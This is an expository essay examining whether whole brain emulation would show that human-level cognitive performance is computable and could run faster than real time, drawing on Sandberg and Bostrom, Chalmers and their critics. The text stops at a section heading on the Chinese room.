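# Whether brain emulation would show that human-level cognitive performance is computable and can be run faster

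## Brains, computers and emulation: the background

Whole brain emulation (emulation, for short) is a proposed technology in which a computer model reproduces the outputs of one particular brain by carrying out the same internal causal steps. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The idea matters outside neuroscience because it is used in an argument about machine intelligence. In that argument, researchers scan the brain of an exceptionally able person, run the resulting model on a computer, and then run it faster than the original. Judging the argument requires a little neuroscience, a definition of "computable", and a fairly strict account of how an emulation differs from other brain models.

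### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. Each keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and when incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron emits a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Spikes from a given neuron are much alike, so most of the information lies in their timing and frequency. In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded from single sensory nerve fibres and found that a stronger stimulus produced more frequent spikes. In recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, often made in clinical patients, neurons frequently average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task, according to a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues).

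A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Neuroscientists think the longer-lasting changes underlie learning and memory. Hormones, slow-acting signalling chemicals, direct electrical links between some neurons and, to some extent, the glial cells that surround neurons also affect the activity.

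The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and only about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* adds a further 84 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence does not properly justify the 86 billion figure and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain vary even more, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). The best estimate for any large part of the brain is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, for the neocortex. The arguments about emulation do not depend on which of these figures is right, but their uncertainty carries over to any estimate of the computing power required.

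A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. No human connectome exists, and the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Even a complete connectome doesn't fully describe how a nervous system works, because electron microscopy, the standard mapping method, shows which neurons connect and where but captures very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a synapse responds to a spike.

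### Computable, and computable by anyone

A result is computable if an ordinary digital computer could produce it by following a step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. For example, a computer can find a whole number's smallest factor greater than 1 by dividing the number by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on, until a division leaves no remainder. For 91, it stops at 7. The procedure needs no insight and works for every whole number above 1. The standard formal version of such a computer is the Turing machine, an idealised device with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936. Turing also proved that no such procedure exists for some well-defined tasks, including determining, for every possible program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

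Using the same procedure to factor a 600-digit number whose two prime factors have about 300 digits each is just as computable, but it takes roughly 10^300 divisions. A machine that performed 10^18 divisions a second would need about 10^282 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Evidence that a task is computable in principle is therefore not yet evidence that it is computable with resources anyone could have. Faster factoring methods exist, but this one makes the difference easy to see.

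In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the technical report that shaped most later work, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list computability and tractability as separate assumptions. They start from the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical process can compute. If brain activity is such a function, then a computer can in principle compute it, but they note that this would not show the computation to be feasible. The tractability assumption is that some practically realisable computer could perform it.

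Their computability assumption is that either brain activity is Turing-computable or anything uncomputable in it makes no relevant difference to behaviour. A brain could therefore contain an uncomputable process and still satisfy the assumption, if that process did not affect what the person said and did.

One set of estimates for the computing power needed to emulate a human brain runs from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand trillion almost entirely because researchers don't know whether a model needs to represent whole neurons, parts of neurons, or molecules. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform a little over 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. That is well above the lowest estimate, but the highest is more than five hundred billion times greater than El Capitan's speed.

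### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's software by reproducing the functions of that other machine's hardware. For them, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal causal dynamics. Zanichelli and colleagues draw the same distinction more precisely. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the system's outputs but need not reproduce the steps that led to them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out those steps at a chosen level of detail.

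Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of the brain at time t, at the chosen level of detail, and let I stand for its inputs. One rule, f, takes the present state to the next one, and another, g, reads off the outputs O:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This second condition excludes a model that works quite differently inside but whose output rule G happens to produce the right results.

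Taken literally, the formula is too strict. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model will do something the original might equally well have done, though it will not match the original's future spike for spike.

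Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the diary's statistical patterns and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate a plausible but invented answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from its stored trace, or report that there was none. The model cannot do this because a diary contains far less information than one would need to work out the state of the writer's brain.

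The diary model is a good example, but it proves a little less than it seems to, because the model fails for lack of training data. A simulation that matched a person's outputs in every situation would also answer the childhood question correctly. But nobody could check every situation, and a match in the situations already checked gives limited assurance about the rest. With an emulation, the assurance comes from the mechanism it shares with the brain.

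Researchers in the field do not use the term "brain simulator" consistently. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, that large language models "are not brain simulators" because their architecture differs from the brain's. In a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense" because they replicate some aspects of human behaviour. The second usage fits the definitions above.

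Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation. They treat fidelity as a separate quantity to measure, defined as how closely the model's activity and behaviour match those of the original brain. They use "whole brain" only for models with at least 90 per cent of the neurons. Schons's own list of indispensable parts consists of a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He writes that no existing model has all of them.

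### Scan, translate, run

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps, the first of which is to scan the brain. Present methods destroy the brain, because technicians must fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would fill roughly 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or two to three billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues would add recordings of neurons at work in the living brain, because structure alone does not determine many of a model's numerical settings. They expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so modellers would have to infer much of the activity from the structure. One of the main disputes is whether any scan could capture enough to emulate a brain.

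In the second step, translation, software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section. This is laborious because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. The software then has to identify synapses and cell types, estimate the strength of each connection, and store the results in a database that a mathematical model of the neurons can use.

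The third step is to run the model, updating the state of every neuron and synapse in small increments of time. The model also needs at least a rough simulated body and surroundings, because a brain without inputs does little of interest. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the three steps require knowledge of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact, but no theory of how the whole produces intelligence. This is much of the approach's appeal, since no such theory exists.

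What a "local rule" looks like is easiest to see in the point-neuron model, the simplest kind in common use for large spiking networks. It treats the neuron as having no shape at all. The neuron sums its inputs, its voltage leaks back towards a resting value, and when the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron emits a spike and resets. In symbols, with u for the voltage and Δt for the length of one time step:

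$$u(t+\Delta t) = u(t) + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\Big[-\big(u(t)-u_{\text{rest}}\big) + R\,I(t)\Big]$$

If the new u is at or above the threshold θ, the program records a spike and sets u to its reset value. Here u_rest is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, R is the membrane's resistance, and I(t) is now the input current. This current is the sum of the contributions from all synapses where a spike has just arrived, each weighted by that synapse's strength.

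For example, suppose a neuron has resting and reset voltages of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a τ of 20 milliseconds, the time step is 1 millisecond, and a steady input makes R × I equal to 30 millivolts. The first step raises the voltage by 30/20 = 1.5 millivolts, to −68.5. The next raises it by slightly less, because the leak now pulls it back towards rest. After 22 steps the voltage passes −50, and the neuron spikes and resets to −70. Repeating this cycle gives about 45 spikes a second. With half the input, the voltage levels off near −55, below the threshold, so the neuron never fires.

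Each update takes a few additions and multiplications and one comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. A network of point neurons is therefore computable, however large it is. It is still unknown whether such a network resembles a brain closely enough. Some more detailed models track the individual ion channels in the membrane, which takes hundreds to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Others divide the neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage.

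### The speed-up factor

The speed-up factor of a brain model is the number of seconds of brain time it simulates per second of clock time. A model with a factor of 1 runs at the same speed as a living brain, and one with a factor of 1,000 simulates a year of brain time in just under nine hours.

Existing human-scale models run much slower than real time. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion point neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real time, which works out to about ten hours of computing. The network was not an emulation, because the researchers estimated its wiring from brain imaging about a million times too coarse to show a single cell. Small models can be much faster. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a model of a single motor neuron that ran at four times real time on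 programmable chips, well before 2008. A model's speed does not show how closely it resembles a brain.

### Two questions, and an emulation that does not exist

The argument from emulation raises two questions. The first is whether a digital computer can produce human-level cognitive performance at all. Cognitive performance here means what a system can do on intellectual tasks, judged by its outputs and not by whether it is conscious. The second question is whether a computer can produce this performance at a speed-up factor above 1. A faithful emulation of a gifted mathematician that took a century to get through one afternoon would settle the first question but leave the second open. A crude network running at ten times real time would settle neither, because it would not perform at human level.

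Both questions also depend on whether one reasons from a working emulation or from the prospect of one. Researchers could give a working emulation problems, compare its answers with the original person's, and time it. No such emulation exists yet, so these tests cannot be run. Sandberg and Bostrom called emulation "only a theoretical technology" in 2008, and the Allen Institute article still puts a human emulation a few decades away. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Scientists have yet to gather the data, which they plan to collect over five years, and questions remain about the project's feasibility. Even if it succeeds, a model trained to match brain data would count as an emulation only if its internal steps also matched the brain's. Anyone who argues from emulation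 today therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that it would work, because describing what a working emulation could do does not show that one is possible.

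## The case that emulation would be a proof of concept

A proof of concept shows that something can be done, though not necessarily in the best way. Those who argue from emulation to superhuman cognition often use emulation in this sense. They argue that a copied brain would think at human level on a computer, and faster on a faster computer, so human ability cannot be the most that a machine could achieve. They can hold this view without believing that anyone will build thinking machines by copying brains. A typical example is *Four Background Claims* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the view that humans are already near the peak of physically possible intelligence. It replied that physics seems to allow a simulation of a human brain at thousands of times normal speed.

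### The emulation argument of 2010

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a formal version. He wanted to know whether machines more intelligent than humans would go on to design still more intelligent ones, and he first needed a reason to think that machines would reach human level at all. By "AI" he means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. His premises are:

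1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless there are defeaters. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

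Support for the first premise comes from biology and physics. Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ of the body appears to fit that definition, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The premise does not require the brain to resemble a computer.

He gives two arguments for the second premise. First, a simulation can in principle follow physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as one likes, and a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. Second, science keeps improving our models of biological systems and has met no obvious limit. Only the second argument is relevant to whether emulation will be possible "before long". Sandberg and Bostrom warn that simulating a brain at the quantum level may be fundamentally infeasible, and they suspect that limits on scanning would be a worse obstacle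 than computing power. The practical case for the premise therefore depends on a coarser model being good enough.

The third premise is nearly true by definition. Chalmers defines emulation as a simulation of internal processes detailed enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour, and he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. By that measure, a system that behaves as an average human would is as intelligent as an average human. He adopts the measure to set aside the objection, made by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that an emulation might lack a mind. He thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

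The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense, so engineers could build an artificial device that used the same quantum processes. This reply preserves his conclusion that there will be AI, but not the claim that an ordinary digital computer could match human performance. Showing that human-level performance is computable therefore requires a stronger premise.

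### The argument in full

Two more things separate this argument from a case for superhuman cognition. It reaches only average human intelligence, and it doesn't mention speed, which Chalmers treats as separate from intelligence (he also doubts that emulation on its own would produce anything more intelligent than a human). Other writers have supplied the missing pieces. Put together, the argument runs:

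1. What a person does, including everything they produce on intellectual tasks, comes from a physical process.
2. A digital computer can compute that process accurately enough to reproduce the person's cognitive performance.
3. A scan of an exceptionally able person can capture everything the computation requires.
4. A computer can run the computation at a speed-up factor above 1.
5. The faster run outperforms any human.

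If steps 1 and 2 are true, human-level performance is computable, even if nobody ever scans a brain. Steps 3 and 4 turn this into a claim about something people could build. But the prospect of emulation can't prove step 2, because expecting an emulation to work already assumes that step.

MIRI defends the first two steps together, arguing that brains are physical systems and that, if certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold, computers can in principle replicate the input and output behaviour of any physical system. Those versions of the thesis are unproven hypotheses about physics. Matching inputs and outputs is only simulation in the strict sense, but that is enough for step 2, which concerns performance. Emulation matters at step 3 because it offers a way to get the right program.

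### The assumptions in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions on which their technical report depends. Each one except multiple realizability belongs to a particular step.

| Assumption | What it claims | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical | 1 |
| Computability | Brain activity is Turing-computable, or its uncomputable aspects make no relevant difference to behaviour | 2 |
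| Scale separation | At some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything smaller | 2 and 3 |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body | 3 |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the smallest parts in the model well enough to simulate them | 3 |
| Non-organicism | Emulation requires knowledge of the parts and their interactions, but no total understanding of the brain | 3 |
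| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could really build can run the model | 4 |
| Multiple realizability | Different physical systems can have the same mental states | None |

The argument does not include multiple realizability as a step because it matters only for whether an emulation would have experiences like the original's. Step 1 requires less than physicalism. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism convenient but not necessary, since an emulation would also have mental properties on some non-physicalist theories. They add that an emulation good enough to do a normal human job does not seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption.

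Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible without scale separation. A system has scale separation when its large-scale behavior is not sensitive to the details of what happens at smaller scales. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without tracking the electric currents underneath, and physicists can model the growth and decay of a laser's light without following individual atoms. Fluid turbulence has no such separation, so predicting its large-scale motion requires simulating the smallest scale as well.

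The brain could resemble either kind of system. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. But this shows only that single neurons can matter. An emulation might still not need detail much finer than the neuron. For instance, it might replace the detailed chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals.

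Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption, as worded, is also weaker than the argument requires. They assume that some level of detail suffices for "one or more" of their higher criteria of success. The lowest of these requires only basic brain activity of the right kind, such as the slow waves of sleep. A model could meet that criterion and still be unable to add two numbers. Step 3 requires the same level of detail to suffice for what they call an individual brain emulation, which keeps most of one particular person's memories and skills.

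Nothing on the list supports the claim that an emulation would run faster than a brain. Simulation tractability requires a computer that can run the model, and Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs at a different speed from the original. Step 5 has no counterpart on the list.

### Doing without a theory of intelligence

Programmers can write an emulator for a games console that plays games whose workings they have never studied. They need to know exactly how the console's processor responds to each instruction, but not why a game uses the instructions it does. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They give the example of rhythms in which many neurons fire together. If these rhythms bind separate features into a single concept, a model with the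 correct neurons and connections would produce both the rhythms and the concepts, even if its builders had never heard of the theory.

Chalmers thought in 2010 that the biggest obstacle to AI was software, since researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. An emulation would take its algorithms from a brain that already has them. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) accepted that intelligence comes from a physical brain, but argued that speed could not be the problem, because people had already built machines with more computing power and speed than the human mind and those machines were nowhere near intelligent. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects fast hardware to produce intelligence, but it doesn't apply to emulation, which would get its intelligence from the scanned brain and only its speed from the hardware.

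Emulation would still require some theory. Sandberg and Bostrom say that nobody could emulate a brain without some understanding of its functions. Researchers need models to work out which data matter, and they need to know something about high-level activity to check whether the emulation is working. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to need a broad understanding of many low-level phenomena, but not an explanation of thought.

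### Why the argument starts from exceptional people

An emulation of an average person, run at 1,000 times normal speed, would do average work very quickly, but people could dispute whether a thousand years of average work would ever produce a great discovery. Emulating one of the best living mathematicians avoids much of that dispute. A faithful emulation could do whatever the mathematician could do, so it would need only extra speed to outperform everyone else.

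Researchers could apparently choose anyone's brain to emulate, because the same scanner would work on any brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, argues in an essay on Read the Sequences that the difference between a person of very low ability and Einstein is tiny in the space of possible brain designs, though it seems enormous in everyday life. Both brains have the same basic parts, so a technology that could copy an ordinary person should need little extension to copy a genius.

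But if the difference between the two brains is slight, a slightly inaccurate emulation might fail to reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation from a "species generic" one, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning without resembling anyone in particular. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 chapter summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also says that the first copies could be humanlike without being copies of specific humans. Such a copy would be strong evidence that human-level performance is computable, but it would not start at the top of the human range. Choosing to emulate an exceptional person therefore makes step 5 easier to defend but step 3 harder.

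AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, points out that no single brain performs as well as the best human on every task. An emulated mathematician would start at the top of the human range in mathematics and perhaps nowhere else. Outperforming the best humans on every task would require a collection of emulations from different fields, which is closer to the team of people that MIRI imagines running at 1,000 times normal speed.

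Writers have also proposed selecting people for emulation on grounds besides ability. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues suggest research on emulating individuals with known motivations, as one possible route to safe AI.

### Speed superintelligence

Bostrom calls the kind of mind described in step 5 a speed superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference work, defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million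 times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

The figures are about right. A book that takes a person ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds at the lower factor of 10,000. Four calendar years, or about 35,000 hours, would take three and a half hours. At a factor of a million, an eight-hour day would be equivalent to eight million hours, or a little over 900 years.

Bostrom also asks the reader to imagine watching a friend drop a teacup while one's own mind runs at 10,000 times normal speed. He says the cup would sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", leaving time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This is an exaggeration, since a cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes. The outside world would still seem almost motionless to such a mind, as he argues,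 but the extra speed would help less than it sounds with any task that involves waiting for the world to respond.

These examples illustrate what a speed-up factor means but give no reason to expect one. Defenders of the argument base that expectation on hardware. The page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to the full argument. It claims that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million to one. If the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster.

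Yudkowsky and Soares present this calculation as a point about what physics allows, and say it doesn't predict how many transistors a full model of a neuron would take. It deals with the delay along a single chain of operations. A brain model also has to run billions of such chains in parallel and pass signals between them, and the Fudan network ran at only 1/120 of real time. The calculation makes a high speed-up physically plausible for some machine, but doesn't show that such a machine could run an emulation.

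Parts of the argument are older than Bostrom's book. Chalmers traces the idea of a "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a short version Yudkowsky published in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end the process long before that, and Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete. The series shows how faster computers could speed up their own improvement, but the argument depends on already having human-level programs, which emulation is meant to supply.

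Sandberg and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's work from 1994 on for the claim that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. Chalmers names the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about superintelligent machines in 1988 and 1998, as one of the few academics to discuss the subject before him. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities of greater-than-human intelligence, and he thought science might do this in any of several ways. Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman later contributed essays on emulation and sudden technological change to a collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. In 2010, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued that software would probably arrive later than hardware, so there could be a glut of computers on which to run many copies of the first human-level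 AI at high speed.

### The argument from evolution

A different argument for human-level AI appeals to evolution. In Chalmers's version, evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so we can produce it too. Engineers have foresight and intelligence, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster. MIRI adds that whatever separates humans from less intelligent animals can't be extremely complicated, because the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection.

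It is uncertain how much this reveals about difficulty. People can ask the question only on a planet where intelligence evolved, so intelligence would seem a natural outcome even if it had required astonishing luck. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that Bostrom himself gives this warning. In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, he and Shulman tried to reduce this uncertainty. *Introduction* (2012), by the philosopher Uziel Awret, reports that they combined probability theory with cases in which separate lineages evolved similar abilities, and concluded that human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable.

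Even if that conclusion is right, evolution made brains out of living cells, so the argument from evolution shows that matter can think but not that a digital computer can. Penrose could accept the argument and still hold that the cells do something no algorithm can. AI Impacts similarly points out that people already create human brains by having children, and that this doesn't straightforwardly imply they can create other systems with the same intelligence. Emulation would be most useful here, because a working emulation on an ordinary computer would show that a digital computer can think.

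AI Impacts also uses a waterfall to explain why a physically possible thing may be impossible to make. The exact sequence of movements in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes was possible, since it happened, but people may never be able to repeat it on purpose. AI Impacts thinks superhuman AI doesn't have this problem. That is plausible for AI in general, since any sufficiently capable design would work. It is less plausible for an emulation, because its builders have to recover the organisation of one particular brain. They don't have to reproduce every movement of every molecule, but how much they can safely leave out again depends on scale separation.

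### Where the opponents part company with it

A strong form of dualism challenges step 1. On this view, something non-physical, such as consciousness, acts on the brain and changes what a person does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one. He adds that it might be possible to emulate even a non-physical influence, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

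Penrose accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. The philosopher J. R. Lucas also rejects step 2. He argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, that no machine can match a human mind. Chalmers lists the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among those who deny that a computer could ever emulate human thought, but notes that Dreyfus's target was the idea of the brain as a system that manipulates symbols by rules. An emulation would contain rules for neurons but not for thoughts, so a critic could agree with Dreyfus about symbols and still accept step 2. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, in Awret's summary, denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. This undercuts Chalmers's support for his second premise. Step 2 requires only enough accuracy to reproduce performance, and the objection doesn't defeat it if the brain's scales separate.

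The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects steps 2 and 3. According to Awret, she regards the brain as non-computational and thinks replacing its neurons is logically conceivable but meaningless in reality. Francis Heylighen, an AI researcher, thinks the brain is inseparable from its immediate surroundings. This conflicts with the assumption of brain-centredness, and so with step 3. The physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites, argues that an emulation would have to go down to the molecular level and that this makes the project infeasible. His objection applies to steps 3 and 4.

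Searle and Block can accept all five steps. They deny that emulating a brain is enough to produce a mind, but none of the steps depends on that claim. Joao Fabiano, in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, calls consciousness perhaps the most debated part of the argument, but that debate matters here only if consciousness contributes something to cognitive performance that a computer could not.

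Some critics accept every earlier step but dispute step 5. Some of them argue that scientific progress is limited mainly by waiting for the results of physical experiments, which would take as long for an emulation as for anyone else. MIRI replies that researchers can speed up many experiments, and that a team thinking 1,000 times faster could quickly develop better tools for the rest.

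## Whether the argument needs physicalism

The argument does not need physicalism. A reader who doubts physicalism might reject step 1, that what a person does comes from a physical process. But step 1 can be replaced by the weaker premise that whatever produces a person's behaviour follows laws that a computer can reproduce closely enough. This premise leaves open what the process consists of and whether anything non-physical also exists.

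Some dualists can accept the argument, so it doesn't require physicalism, but physicalism isn't sufficient for it either. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci rejects dualism, yet he suspects that human intelligence "may not be algorithmic". In a postscript he explains that he meant only that brains are not directly analogous to computers, which a defender of emulation can grant. Penrose also holds that the uncomputable process he proposes is physical.

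### Views on which physical causes are enough

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of views about machine consciousness, describes physicalism as probably the dominant view today. It defines physicalism as the view that a system's mental state cannot change unless its physical state changes too. Some physicalists identify each experience with a particular brain state. Others hold that pain, for example, is whatever plays a certain causal role, so very different physical systems could be in pain. This difference doesn't matter here, because on both accounts physical causes produce the behaviour.

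Property dualists believe in one kind of substance with two kinds of properties. In their view, a brain has physical properties, such as its mass and the activity of its neurons, and it also has experiences, which no physical description captures. Laws of nature determine which experience occurs when a brain is in a given physical state. If experiences don't affect the brain in return, physical causes still suffice for everything the person says and does. A modeller could then leave experience out and predict the same behaviour. Chalmers can therefore sympathise with a kind of dualism and still defend the emulation argument.

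On this view, a property dualist's lectures about consciousness have sufficient physical causes, like the rest of her behaviour, so a faithful emulation of her would give similar lectures whether or not it experienced anything. Philosophers often object to property dualism on these grounds, but the objection does not affect a claim about cognitive performance.

Even idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, is compatible with the argument. Chandaria and colleagues describe modern idealists as holding that this mental reality is objective and lawful, and as expecting science to find the same structure in it as it would if physicalism were true. Building an emulation requires knowledge of that structure but not of its ultimate nature.

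### A mind that acts on the brain

Interactive dualism is harder to reconcile with the argument. On this view a non-physical mind changes what the brain does, so equations for the brain alone would sometimes predict its behavior incorrectly. Descartes held the best-known version, in which mind and matter are separate substances. Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him in 1643 how an immaterial thing could move a body, and Chandaria and colleagues think nobody has answered her satisfactorily. Some property dualists face a similar question because they believe that sufficiently complex physical systems acquire mental properties with new causal powers that can't be derived from the physics of the parts.

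A small change to Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, in which f takes the inputs I and the brain's state x(t) to its next state, shows what is at stake. Let m(t) be the state of the non-physical mind, and let h be the rule by which it changes:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t), m(t)), \qquad m(t+1) = h(x(t), m(t))$$

If f and h are both computable, a computer could in principle run them together and produce the person's behaviour. Chalmers left this possibility open. Interactive dualism contradicts step 2 only if the mind's influence follows no computable rule.

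It may still defeat step 3. A scanner images tissue, so it would record x and miss m. If minds are separate substances, two people could have identical brains and different minds, and an emulation built from a scan might start in the wrong mental state. The version with new causal powers does less damage. If the brain's state fixes the mind's state, then m(t) equals some function p(x(t)), and the first equation becomes:

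$$x(t+1) = f\big(I, x(t), p(x(t))\big)$$

Everything on the right-hand side now depends on the inputs and the brain, so a scan could suffice. But p might depend on the state of the whole brain at once. Researchers would then have to study whole working brains to discover p, rather than work only from the parts and their local rules, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to.

### The causal closure of the physical

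The usual case against interactive dualism rests on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If the principle is true, no physical event in the brain needs a non-physical mind to cause it.

One argument for it comes from the conservation of energy and momentum. A mind that pushed an ion through a membrane would give the brain energy or momentum that nothing physical had lost. Another argument comes from physiology. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley reproduced the shape and speed of a spike in the squid's giant axon using equations for the flow of ions across the membrane, with no extra force. Later researchers have followed the chain from spike to synapse to muscle in great detail without finding a point where a non-physical cause was needed. These findings could have turned out differently, since many earlier physiologists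 had expected to find vital forces in living tissue.

An interactionist can reply that energy is conserved only in a system that nothing outside it affects. The dispute is about whether the brain is such a system, so the first argument assumes its conclusion. I think a defender of closure has to concede this and rely on physiology. The interactionist can then point out that the most exact measurements come from single fibres, tissue slices and small groups of cells, and that nobody has checked every synapse of a person solving a problem. Since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, an effect too small to notice might still change what a person decides.

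Quantum physics appears to leave room for a nonphysical mind to influence the brain, because it gives only the odds of some events. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that the mind alters the probability that a spike will release transmitter at a synapse. Such an influence might need no energy, but it would still leave statistical traces. Suppose that each of two synapses releases transmitter on 30 per cent of spikes, independently of the other. Both should release it together 9 per cent of the time. A mind that coordinated them could keep each at 30 per cent, but the joint figure would rise above 9 per cent, and an experimenter who had allowed for shared physical causes could detect the excess. If all the joint figures matched what physics predicts, the mind's choices would look exactly like chance, and an emulation that drew random numbers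 with the same odds would do as well on average.

Interactionism is therefore consistent, but no accepted measurement supports it. Causal closure is more likely to be true. Even so, it supports only the first half of the weaker premise, since physical causes might be uncomputable.

### The man in the Chinese room

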